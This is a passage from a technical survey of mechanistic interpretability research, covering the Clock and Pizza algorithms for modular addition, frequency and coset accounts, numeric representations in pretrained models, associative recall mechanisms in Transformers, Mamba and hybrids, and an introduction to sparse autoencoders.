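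*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described a second algorithm, which averages the two points. The average of the points for 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies at 210° and is cos 30°, or about 0.87, from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same angle as 60°, so the answer is again 2. Doubling works because the midpoint always lies either at half the sum of the two angles or directly opposite, and the 180° between those positions becomes a full turn when doubled. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 therefore lie on one line through the centre. The regions around such lines look like slices of pizza.

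The Pizza algorithm can double an angle without multiplying the inputs together. For any angle *t*, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t. Networks can easily compute absolute values with ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Zhong and colleagues give a simple version that, for 8 and 6, produces an angle of about 63° instead of 60°, but the closest number is still 2. The networks they examined used a more complicated version.

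Both algorithms end by giving every candidate answer *c* a score, and the highest score wins. If *w* is the angle between successive numbers, the scores are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so Pizza's scores get weaker as the inputs move apart on the circle. Clock's scores don't have this factor and are equally strong for every pair of inputs.

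The difference matters most for a sum such as 8 + 2. Clock adds 240° and 60° to get 300°, which is 10. But the two points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no angle to double. The midpoint is also the centre for 1 + 7 and 3 + 9, although these sums have different answers. Pizza therefore needs another frequency, a second circle with a different angle between successive numbers. If that angle is 60°, 8 and 2 both land at 120°. On the original dial, the number opposite 120° is 10, at 300°. The same rule gives 8 for 1 + 7 and 0 for 3 + 9.

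With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but Pizza is still unreliable for pairs that are nearly opposite. A Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right when Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of its circles, and 91.4 per cent with three circles. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right. The Pizza network also contained companion circles of the kind that corrects 8 + 2, but they contributed little to its final answers. It relied mainly on combining its three main circles, which helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on the others.

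### Attention strength and width

To find out which networks use which algorithm, Zhong and colleagues started from two one-layer Transformers. One had ordinary attention. In the other, attention was constant, so the layer gave both numbers equal weight whatever they were. The researchers made designs in between by mixing the two:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

*M* holds the learned attention weights, *J* is a matrix of ones, and *α* is the attention rate. The one-layer networks were trained with attention rates between 0 and 1 and widths between 32 and 512, where width is the length of the network's internal vectors. The networks with two to four layers had a width of 128.

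They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. One of them, "gradient symmetricity", compares the effect on a candidate answer's score of slightly changing the first number's vector with the effect of slightly changing the second's. Pizza only uses the sum of the vectors, so both changes have the same effect and the measure is close to 1. Clock multiplies the inputs, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the ordinary one 0.33.

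"Distance irrelevance" measures how little the distance between two inputs affects the score that a network gives to the correct answer. It is the average spread of this score among pairs of inputs that are the same distance apart, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means that distance largely determines the score, as it does in Pizza. The value was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

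At a width of 128, the networks changed clearly from Pizza to Clock as the attention rate rose. Wider networks switched at higher attention rates, and the boundary between the two algorithms was almost a straight line. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, whose weights remain single numbers. On this account, two one-layer Transformers can use different algorithms because one is wider.

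However, the researchers drew this boundary using only networks whose number vectors formed clean circles, which were 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones. The standard was strict, so some excluded networks may have had nearly circular arrangements, but others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that networks learn different solutions than that there are exactly two.

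*On the geometry and topology of representations* disputes whether even Clock and Pizza are different in practice. Its analysis included two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and released, one of each type. In networks of this kind, the input to a neuron in the first layer after attention is close to a sum of two waves:

cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂)

Here *n* is the modulus, *f* is the frequency, and the phases *φ₁* and *φ₂* set where each wave peaks. If the two phases match in every neuron of a given frequency, the neurons receive only the sum of two points on a circle, as in Pizza, and the possible sums fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons receive both points separately, and the possible pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

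Both networks had the disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation in each. In both, the neurons were most active when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of Pizza. The torus appeared in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network without attention, that received the two number vectors side by side instead of added together. So architecture affected the geometry through how the network combined its inputs, not through how strong its attention was.

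This shows that the two networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought, but it may not show that they are the same throughout. The disc describes what enters one layer of neurons. The two earlier measures depend on everything up to the final scores, and the networks differed greatly on those measures.

### From modular addition to other groups

Chughtai and colleagues found networks multiplying matrices in group tasks, including modular addition. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and a turn of 240° followed by one of 180° has the same effect as a turn of 60°. To score a candidate answer, the network in effect multiplies the product of the two inputs' matrices by the inverse of the candidate's matrix, then adds up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when the candidate is right. For rotations, the total is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice Clock's score. Choosing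 a set of matrices for modular addition means choosing a frequency.

The researchers checked this account in detail on their main network, which learned to combine reorderings of five objects. Of its 128 hidden neurons, 119 worked with one set of four-by-four matrices, seven tracked only whether a reordering was odd or even, and two were always off. When the researchers deleted the product of the four-by-four matrices, the network's error rose far above that of random guessing. Deleting the parts of the neurons' activity that the algorithm does not use did no harm.

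The seed affects which matrices a network learns and, in part, the order in which it learns them. Across 50 seeds, networks consistently learned the odd-or-even distinction first. In the main network, it appeared after about 250 passes through the data, while the four-by-four matrices took about 50,000. Networks usually learned smaller matrices before larger ones. They also learned one set of four-by-four matrices more often than another, even though the less common set would have given better performance for weights of the same overall size.

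*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of variation. It proves that in two-layer networks, frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The winner depends on how strong each frequency is in the random starting weights and how well its phases already line up. A researcher might therefore be able to predict the frequencies from the starting weights, but could not do so from the task and architecture alone.

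Dashiell Stander and colleagues also dispute the claim that all these networks share one algorithm. They studied networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and concluded that the networks sort the reorderings into classes, called cosets, instead of multiplying matrices. A later account of modular addition builds on this idea.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) claim that MLPs and Transformers all solve modular addition by the same abstract algorithm. The proposed algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders.

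The sum 8 + 6 (mod 12) shows how the exact theorem works. Twelve is 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor. 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 6 leaves 0, so the answer must leave 2, which means it is 2, 5, 8 or 11. 8 leaves 0 when divided by 4, and 6 leaves 2, so the answer must also leave 2 when divided by 4, which means it is 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so the sum is 2. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder.

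A neuron can represent a coset with a wave. Suppose the modulus is 66 and the neuron's response rises and falls 11 times over the numbers from 0 to 65. The wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on. If the modulus is 67, which is prime, the numbers can't be split in this way, and a wave with 11 cycles repeats roughly every 6.09 numbers. If the response to 0 is 1, the responses to 6 and 12 are 0.996 and 0.98, and the response keeps falling slowly with each further step of six. McCracken and colleagues use the term "approximate coset" for a set like this, whose members are not equivalent but produce similar responses in the neuron.

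Formally, an approximate coset around *c* is the set

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

where *d* is the step that moves the wave on by the smallest possible amount. In the example with 67 it is six, counting backwards. A neuron responds strongly when each input lies in a suitable approximate coset, and it then raises the scores of a third approximate coset, which contains the correct answer. Each frequency leaves many candidates, but the correct answer is the only one to which all the frequencies give their highest score.

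This leads to a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues model the score of candidate *k* as a sum over *m* frequencies chosen at random:

h(k) = Σ cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n)

For the correct answer every cosine is 1, so the score is *m*. For a wrong answer the cosines differ and partly cancel out. The researchers proved that, with probability at least *ρ*, the correct answer beats every other by more than *δm* if

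m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough to give at least an even chance that the lead exceeds a tenth of the top score when the modulus is 59. Eight are enough when the modulus is 5,900, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the modulus, O(log n).

To test this, the researchers trained MLPs and Transformers with one to four layers. They varied the modulus over several orders of magnitude and included primes, numbers with many factors and powers of two. A logarithmic curve fitted the number of frequencies very well in MLPs and in Transformers with either constant or ordinary attention. In many networks, the researchers could also replace the neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy. For the later layers of Transformers, they needed another kind of wave, one that depends directly on *a* + *b*, as Clock's scores do.

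An MLP with a single hidden layer and no learned number vectors did not follow the pattern. It learned every possible frequency, about half the modulus in number. Adding either a second hidden layer or learned vectors reduced this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. The theorem establishes how many frequencies are enough, but not that training will stop there.

### Whether the shared algorithm is too abstract

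As with the "induction circuit", a loose enough description would fit every network that does the task, even one that has memorised all the answers. The description in terms of approximate cosets is more specific, but part of it is true almost by definition. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every wave-shaped neuron satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, and they attribute the simplicity of the proof to the power of their definition. So once researchers know that a network's neurons are wave-shaped, they learn little more from the claim that those neurons respond to approximate cosets.

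McCracken and colleagues reply that an abstract algorithm is still an algorithm. Programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures, and Clock and Pizza could likewise be two implementations of one algorithm. The researchers also made predictions that could have failed. The neurons might not have been wave-shaped, or the number of frequencies might have grown in proportion to the modulus, as it did in the simplest MLPs.

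The researchers first expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus had suitable factors, but this hypothesis failed. The networks favoured frequencies that divide the modulus, but they often learned just one of these along with several that don't. The researchers widened the hypothesis to include approximate cosets after seeing this, so the fact that the new version fits those networks is weak support for it. The logarithmic growth is better support because it held over a wide range of moduli.

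The reply succeeds for some purposes. A researcher can use the abstract account to predict that an untested network will have wave-shaped neurons and use a few frequencies, at least if the network has learned number vectors. She can't predict which frequencies, since that depends on the starting weights. She also can't predict whether the network will be less certain about 8 + 2 than about 8 + 6 unless she knows whether it works like Clock or like Pizza, a difference that the abstract account omits by design. Two networks can therefore count as having the same algorithm for the purpose of one prediction and different algorithms for another.

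The evidence also covers few architectures, since McCracken and colleagues tested MLPs and Transformers but no recurrent or state-space models. Gavin McCracken and Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja led both this study and the one that found the disc in Clock and Pizza networks, so neither study independently confirms the other.

### Number representations in language models

Studies from 2024 and 2025 found that Transformer language models represent numbers in regular cycles and use these cycles when they add, although they learn about numbers from text and nobody instructs them to add this way. Fu and colleagues found cycles of two, five and ten in every pretrained model they examined, including Transformers such as Llama and DeepSeek-V3, state-space models such as Mamba, and older systems that only assign a fixed vector to each word.

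The frequencies of numbers in text can produce such cycles on their own, so the stricter test is again whether a linear classifier can predict a number's remainder from its vector. Fu and colleagues ran this test on eight pretrained models with between 124 million and 671 billion weights, two of them state-space models. All eight scored above 98 out of 100 for remainders after division by two, five and ten.

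Agreement was much weaker for other divisors. For division by seven, DeepSeek-V3 scored 84 and the other seven models were near chance. For division by three, one state-space model scored 99 and the other scored 49, while the Transformers ranged from chance to nearly perfect. Differences within each type were thus larger than any consistent difference between the types. But the models differed in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture.

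Fu and colleagues therefore trained models of about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens, using two optimisers, Muon and AdamW. The models included a Transformer, Mamba-2 (a later version of Mamba) and Gated DeltaNet (a recurrent design). The scores below are for reading a number's last digit.

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
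| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

All three architectures learned usable number vectors, and which did best depended on the optimiser. The LSTM that stayed at chance had trained on the same text. Its failure was largely due to a missing component rather than to recurrence itself. When the researchers added residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, the LSTM scored 39 for the last digit and 85 for telling odd from even.

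The Transformer's performance also depended on the information in its training text. Replacing the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers from elsewhere reduced its last-digit score from 85.4 to 28.8. Leaving the text unchanged but preventing the model from connecting any number with another gave a score of 45.0. The model apparently learned from both the words around a number and other numbers nearby.

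Fu and colleagues also trained Transformers only on addition. The models read numbers as tokens of up to three digits. To add nine-digit numbers, a model has to add the corresponding tokens, keep the last three digits of each result and carry the rest, so each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000. Under both optimisers, the models developed the same cycles and scored almost perfectly for division by two, five and ten.

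When the sums never exceeded 999, every number fitted into one token, so nothing had to wrap around. The models' number vectors varied with the optimiser and the seed, and their scores stayed near chance. All of these models had the same architecture and were learning to add, but they converged only when tokenisation made the task modular.

The base also affected which cycles appeared. Models that added six-digit numbers in base 15 developed cycles of three, five and fifteen. In base 16, the models had no consistent cycles and scored at chance. Fu and colleagues think this is because 16, unlike 10 and 15, isn't the product of two smaller numbers with no common factor greater than 1. However, they tested for exact remainders, so they could have missed approximate cosets like those McCracken and colleagues found in small networks, including some whose modulus was a power of two.

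## Recall from context in Transformers and state-space models

Researchers often compare state-space models with Transformers on recall from context, which means retrieving something from earlier in the input, as the two models did when they supplied "Ortega". The task depends directly on how a model stores earlier input, which is the main difference between the two designs.

### Associative recall

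The standard test reduces recall to pairs of symbols. The model reads a sequence such as

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

and must answer 3, because 3 followed C earlier. The letters are keys, the digits are values and the final C is the query. The pairs change at random from one sequence to the next, so a model can't learn during training that C goes with 3. This task is called associative recall. A harder version, multi-query associative recall, asks for several values after a single list of pairs.

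In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) write that performance on associative recall is highly correlated with performance at language modelling. Designers of new architectures therefore use recall as an early test that needs little compute, and they usually judge the result by accuracy alone.

### Induction and direct retrieval

A Transformer typically solves the task by induction, using two attention layers. In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the previous token and copies information about it, so the vector at 3 records that C came before it. In the second layer, a head at the final C searches for a position whose vector records a preceding C, finds the 3 and copies it to the output. This search depends on what the first layer stored, so the two steps can't happen in the same layer.

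In direct retrieval, a single layer forms the association and reads it. Linear attention is a simple example of how this might work. It leaves out the softmax, so it can summarise earlier input in a state of fixed size. When a pair arrives, the layer multiplies the value by the key's vector and adds the result to the state. If A is the vector (1, 0), C is (0, 1) and the values are ordinary numbers, the state after "A 2 C 3" is 2·(1, 0) + 3·(0, 1) = (2, 3). When C appears again, the layer multiplies the state by C's vector, entry by entry, and adds the results to get 2·0 + 3·1 = 3.

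This arithmetic assumes the layer has the key and value at the same time. But in the sequence they arrive one after the other, so something must carry C forward by at least one step.

### How an interchange intervention works

Both mechanisms output 3, so accuracy can't tell them apart. Arora and colleagues used interchange interventions, which replace an internal activation with the one from another input to test whether it causes the behaviour. For the example above, the procedure is as follows:

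1. Run the model on the original sequence. Record its activations and the probability it gives to 3.
2. Change the first C to another letter, giving "A 2 K 3 F 9 D 1 C". Nothing now connects C with 3, so the probability of 3 should collapse.
3. Run the changed sequence again, but at one chosen place in the network, put back the activation from the original run.
4. Check whether the probability of 3 recovers.

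Arora and colleagues trained two-layer networks and restored activations at the input to the second layer. If restoring the vector at the value brings the answer back, the first layer must have copied the key there, as in induction. If restoring the vector at the query brings it back, the first layer has already completed the recall. If only restoring the vector at the original key works, the first layer has not associated the key with its value, and the second layer must do all of the recall.

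### Results for seven architectures

The researchers compared a Transformer with six other designs. Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention. DeltaNet is a form of linear attention that corrects what it has stored under a key instead of just adding to it. Mamba and H3 are state-space models, and Hyena and BaseConv rely on convolutions.

Each sequence had 32 key–value pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. The researchers trained every design from scratch on about 100,000 sequences, using widths from 16 to 256 and a range of learning rates. They reported the best result for each width. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in per cent, at width 256.

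| Architecture | Original | Key changed | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

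BaseConv and H3 barely learned the task. The other five models recovered either fully or not at all, depending on what the researchers restored. The Transformer and Based recovered only with the value restored, and Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena only with the query restored. Mamba's score is eight points from that of Based, which uses a different mechanism, and 60 points from that of Hyena, which uses the same one.

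The result also led to a testable prediction. If the Transformer and Based need one layer to store the key at the value and another to read it, they should fail with a single layer, and Mamba should not. The one-layer Transformer and Based did fail, while one-layer Mamba got 96 per cent of answers right, compared with 91 per cent for two-layer Mamba.

The location varied somewhat even within one design. The Mamba network of width 32 recovered when the researchers restored the key, which means its second layer performed the whole task.

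### What Mamba's short convolution does

The term "direct retrieval" specifies which layer performs the retrieval, but not how. Mamba's short convolution, which reaches back three tokens, may carry the key forward. To test this, Arora and colleagues trained Mamba networks with shorter convolutions. Mamba succeeded at the task with a convolution covering two tokens, but failed with one covering only the current token or with no convolution.

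They then intervened inside the layer, on the convolution's output. If Mamba worked just like a Transformer, information about C would appear at the 3. That happened in only one of the ten networks that had learned the task to any useful degree, and in that network it happened in the second layer. In the other nine, the information appeared one token later, at the next key, F. By then the convolution's window of recent tokens includes C, 3 and F, so the layer can store the key C and its value 3 as a pair. The researchers therefore reclassified Mamba's method as induction.

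Researchers disagree about how much Mamba depends on its convolution. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained one-layer Mamba networks on multi-query recall and searched more finely than earlier studies for a good learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Mamba scored 99 per cent with the convolution and 98 per cent without it. It learned only within a narrow range of learning rates, which earlier searches could easily have missed. Arora and colleagues also tried a range of rates, but they used a different task and training data, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

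Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, compared models with and without the convolution, keeping the state at 1,024 numbers. In a design modelled on Mamba-2, accuracy with 32 pairs was 0.59 with the convolution and at most 0.17 without it at any learning rate tested. In Gated DeltaNet, tuning closed most of the gap, and accuracy was 0.87 without the convolution and nearly 1 with it. These results are preliminary and come from networks of about 29,000 weights, and the study's version of Mamba-2 trains less well than the official one. Together, the three studies make it likely that the convolution helps recurrent designs learn recall, but they don't support the general claim that Mamba cannot recall without it.

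### Associative Treecall

In associative recall, a value always comes straight after its key, so a network can link them by position alone. In ordinary language, the distance between related words varies. In "Maria, who had missed her train, ordered soup, and Tom ordered fish", for example, a reader has to connect Maria with soup across several words.

Arora and colleagues designed a task called Associative Treecall to capture this. A random grammar generates each sequence as a tree of parent and child symbols. Each query tests one parent–child link, and the distance between parent and child varies. Because the grammar makes some pairings more common than others, a network can sometimes predict the answer even after the researchers change the key, so the scores don't fall as low as before.

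The Transformer and Based again stored the association at the value, as did BaseConv, which had failed the simpler task. The other designs again used direct retrieval. Mamba matched or beat every other design at every width, even though its convolution reaches back only three tokens.

When the researchers removed the convolution, Mamba still learned the task, scoring 93.4 per cent at width 256, slightly above Based. The interventions now restored the answer mainly at the value. Mamba had learned to store the association in one layer and read it in the next, as a Transformer does. Arora and colleagues suggest that this could explain the induction-like mechanisms that others have found in Mamba models trained on ordinary text.

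In another test, the researchers held back a fifth of the possible query–answer pairings during training. All designs did worse on the unseen pairings, with the width-256 Transformer falling from 96 to 68 per cent. But the networks mostly used the same mechanism for seen and unseen pairings, and those that used induction did not generalise consistently better than those that used direct retrieval.

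### One mechanism or two

Mamba and the Transformer both perform induction if the term means linking a key with its value and then using the query to fetch the value. But the pairs are random, so any network that reliably answers correctly must do this. Saying that a network performs induction therefore adds little information beyond its scores.

The narrower description "the first layer stores the key at the value, and the second layer reads it from there" is more informative. It correctly predicted that one-layer versions of the Transformer and Based would fail, but it is false of ordinary Mamba. For predicting the effect of removing a layer or component, Mamba's mechanism therefore counts as different from the one in the Transformer and Based.

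However, which of the two mechanisms a network learns does not always match the division between Transformers and state-space models. It depends on whether the network has a component that combines neighbouring tokens with little computation, and on whether the task puts keys next to their values. Mamba without its convolution learned the two-layer method on Associative Treecall. Okpekpe and Orvieto made the opposite change, adding a short convolution to a one-layer Transformer, and its accuracy on multi-query recall rose from 2 to 99 per cent. Applying the convolution to the keys alone or to the values alone was enough. A researcher can therefore predict the mechanism in a new design better by looking for such a component than by considering which family the design belongs to.

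### More pairs than the state can hold

The most important practical difference appears as the list of pairs gets longer. In the earlier arithmetic example, the state held two pairs without interference because the vectors for A and C were perpendicular. Adding the pair "F 9", with F as the vector (0.6, 0.8), changes the state to (2 + 5.4, 3 + 7.2) = (7.4, 10.2), and the query C returns 10.2 instead of 3. Two dimensions allow only two perpendicular vectors, so the third pair interferes with the others.

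A longer state puts off this problem but can't remove it. Suppose there are *n* keys and each could have any of *V* values. That gives *Vⁿ* possible lists. To answer every query correctly, the network's state must be different for each list, and a state of *b* bits can take only 2ᵇ forms. Therefore

b ≥ n · log₂ V

With 4,096 possible values, a network with a fixed-size state needs at least 12 bits of state for each pair, however it uses that state. It therefore needs 384 bits for 32 pairs and 120,000 bits for 10,000 pairs. Jelassi and colleagues proved a similar limit for copying, which requires a state that grows in proportion to the length of the text. A Transformer avoids the limit because its memory grows with every token it reads.

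Trained networks need a much larger state than this minimum. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found that linear attention with a state of *S* numbers could recall about *S*/32 pairs when the vocabulary had 8,192 symbols. A state of 1,024 numbers therefore held about 32 pairs. At 16 bits per number, that state has over 16,000 bits, while the counting argument requires only about 400. State size affected capacity more than the number of weights or the arrangement of heads did. Quadrupling the vocabulary reduced capacity only slightly, to *S*/36.

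Other studies found the same pattern. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives a requirement for Mamba that, like the formula above, grows in proportion to the number of facts and with the logarithm of the vocabulary. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) tested lists of 32 to 4,096 pairs and found that each doubling of the state roughly doubled the number of pairs a network could store. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), a recurrent design needed a larger state for each longer list, while the accuracy of ordinary attention never fell below 0.999.

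Equal scores on short lists are therefore poor evidence that two designs will score equally on long ones. Boesch and Wee found that their recurrent designs differed in recall only when the lists were long relative to the state. With a large enough state, every design solved every list in the test.

Architectures that share a mechanism may still differ in capability. Based and the Transformer responded in the same way to every intervention at 32 pairs, so by that test they share a mechanism. But Based does its lookup with linear attention, whose state has a fixed size, and the counting argument implies that as lists grow, it must eventually fail on some that a Transformer could still handle. The interventions correctly predicted that both would fail with one layer, but they did not measure capacity, which depends on how each design stores earlier context.

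### The September 2026 comparison

*A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) studies recall as part of a larger problem. The model reads a stream of noisy data in which each item has one of *R* keys. To make its next prediction, it must find the most recent item with a given key and combine it with a running estimate based on all the data so far.

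They proved that a Transformer can do this with vectors whose length grows only as the logarithm of *R*. Vectors of that length can give each key a distinguishable direction, and softmax can then pick out the best match among the tokens the model has kept. The state-space models they analysed need a state that grows almost in proportion to *R*, because the state has to be ready before the next key arrives and so must hold a separate record for every candidate.

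The proofs concern simplified designs, so Arda and colleagues also trained a two-layer Transformer similar to Llama and a two-layer Mamba-2. They scored predictions on a scale where 0 means ignoring the past and 1 is the best possible, and looked for the smallest width at which each design reached 0.8. As *R* rose from 8 to 128, the required width stayed between 10 and 24 for the Transformer but grew rapidly for Mamba-2.

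The advantage comes from softmax, not from the Transformer architecture itself. With 32 keys, a Transformer without softmax performed far below the best possible, as did a version of Mamba-2 whose state updates did not depend on the input.

Mamba-2 had the advantage on a different task, in which each outcome arrived exactly 16 steps after the item it belonged to. The model could therefore find the item by counting back instead of searching by key, which Mamba-2's convolution can do with little memory. Among networks that scored above 0.8, the smallest memory used by a Transformer was 5.2 times the smallest used by a Mamba-2. The Transformer's advantage in associative recall therefore applies to finding items by their content and doesn't show that Transformers are better at using context in general.

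### Failures caused by training

A state-space model can fail on a long input without running out of memory. Boesch and Wee gave their networks four pairs, followed by irrelevant tokens and then a query. Designs that had handled 32 pairs performed at chance at every input length, including the shortest. Limited capacity can't explain this, because four pairs take up much less memory than 32.

The researchers then kept the same design and changed the training schedule to control how far the query was from the pairs. Accuracy rose from 0.021, which is chance, to 1.000. The improvement was not reliable, since only seven in ten seeds learned the task with this schedule. When the researchers instead gave the networks more answers to learn from in each sequence, only one in ten did. But even one success shows that the design was already capable of the task.

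Okpekpe and Orvieto found something similar with copying. A Mamba network with 24 layers and 150 million weights copied 16 per cent of test strings correctly, while one with the same number of weights in 12 wider layers copied all of them. Comparing a Transformer with the first network would have suggested a large difference between the two families, which would have disappeared if the second network had been used instead.

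The counting argument gives a firm reason to expect that every fixed-size state will fail at some length. A failure in an experiment is weaker evidence about the architecture, because the learning rate or training schedule may have caused it. Before generalising, a researcher needs to check whether the length at which the model fails changes with the size of the state.

### Recall in large hybrid models

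Several recent language models, including Qwen3.5, Granite 4.0 and Nemotron-H, are hybrids in which most layers are recurrent and a few use ordinary attention. The attention layers keep every token, so the limit on fixed-size states doesn't apply to the model as a whole. The small-scale experiments suggest that the attention layers should handle recall.

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled attention in RecurrentGemma and Jamba. The models' accuracy at retrieving a fact from the context fell to zero, and the recurrent layers did not make up for the loss. Keeping only 15 per cent of the attention heads was enough for almost perfect retrieval. They concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on attention.

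Later work found that the recurrent layers are needed too. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one of the values. Removing the first recurrent layer reduced accuracy to 5 per cent or less, even with all the attention layers intact. Another group of recurrent layers, just before the attention layer that retrieves the value, determines which entry that layer looks up. When the researchers took this group's output from a prompt about one key and inserted it into a prompt about another, the 9-billion-weight Qwen model answered the first prompt's question in 99 per cent of cases.

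Qwen's recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet and Granite's are Mamba-2, and the two companies trained their models separately. Even so, when Zeng and colleagues replaced this group of layers in Granite with the one from Qwen, without changing either model's weights, the combined model answered 92 to 94 per cent of questions correctly. This is unusually direct evidence that differently built parts can do the same job, since one worked in place of the other. The evidence covers only specifying what to look up, because ordinary attention did the lookup in both models.

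Models varied more in how much they depended on that group of layers. Removing it left the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at 100 per cent, because later attention layers recovered the answer. Accuracy fell to 13 per cent in the smallest Qwen model and to zero in the smallest Granite model.

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, used two-step questions. In one example, the ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden, and the model has to say where the ball is. In all twelve models they examined, including ordinary Transformers and hybrids, a layer containing attention performed the step from "Alice" to "garden". In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95 per cent of this step on one version of the task, although only four of the model's layers use attention.

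The researchers also altered the memory in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer so that Alice was in the kitchen. In four of seven hybrids, this raised the odds of "kitchen" relative to "garden", by a factor of up to 2.7. The change was too small to alter which answer came first when the models ran normally, but it shows that "exclusively" was too strong. One of the four was a smaller model that NVIDIA had made by cutting down and retraining a larger one, and the larger model showed no such effect. Kale and colleagues conclude that neither the type of architecture nor the training text determines which hybrids do this.

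Attention did most of the lookup in every hybrid in these three studies, which covered models from several companies and at least two kinds of recurrent layer. But the prompts in the two later studies contained only eight pairs or 17 facts, too few to test the limits of any of these models' recall, so the results don't show how well a hybrid with four attention layers would recall one fact among thousands.

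## Shared features in language models of different design

The recall experiments studied a single capability that researchers could reduce to a list of letters and digits. Few of the thousands of other things a trained language model can do are so easy to isolate. Researchers can instead compare everything two models represent, feature by feature, and count how many features in one have a counterpart in the other. This requires a unit that exists in both designs.

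### Why single neurons cannot be matched

Li and colleagues could match their image classifiers unit by unit because all four had the same design. In a Transformer, the obvious units to match are the neurons of the small network that processes each token after attention. Mamba has no such separate network. Each of its blocks both mixes information between tokens and processes individual tokens, so nothing in it clearly corresponds to a Transformer's neurons.

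Neurons are awkward to compare across networks, even when both networks have them. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as a punctuation mark and a topic. Two networks may also hold the same information but divide it differently among their neurons, as the AlexNets did with faces.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a Transformer from the family that Trott studied, with a Mamba model that has 130 million weights. It correlated Pythia's neurons with the outputs of a roughly comparable operation inside Mamba's blocks and found almost no similarity. But neurons match poorly even between models of the same design. In earlier work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons recurred across Transformers that differed only in their random seed. The near-zero result is therefore weak evidence about whether Pythia and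 Mamba represent the same things.

### How a sparse autoencoder supplies comparable units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activity of a finished model. Its input is the vector *x* that the model produces for a token at some layer. The autoencoder checks *x* against a large dictionary of features and then tries to rebuild *x* from the few that are active:

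fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Here *wᵢ* is the pattern that feature *i* looks for and *bᵢ* shifts the threshold at which it becomes active. Because of the ReLU, a feature is either off or on to some degree. The vector *dᵢ* is the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt vector *x̂*. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the error in rebuilding *x*. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the features, weighted by *λ*.

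Suppose, for example, that *x* has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for surnames, (0, 1) for digits and (0.6, 0.8) for French words. The vector (1.2, 1.6) could be 1.2 units of "surname" plus 1.6 of "digit", or 2 units of "French". Both rebuild it exactly, but the total activity is 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty makes training favour the second. A dictionary can therefore hold more features than the vector has numbers, as long as only a few are active at once.

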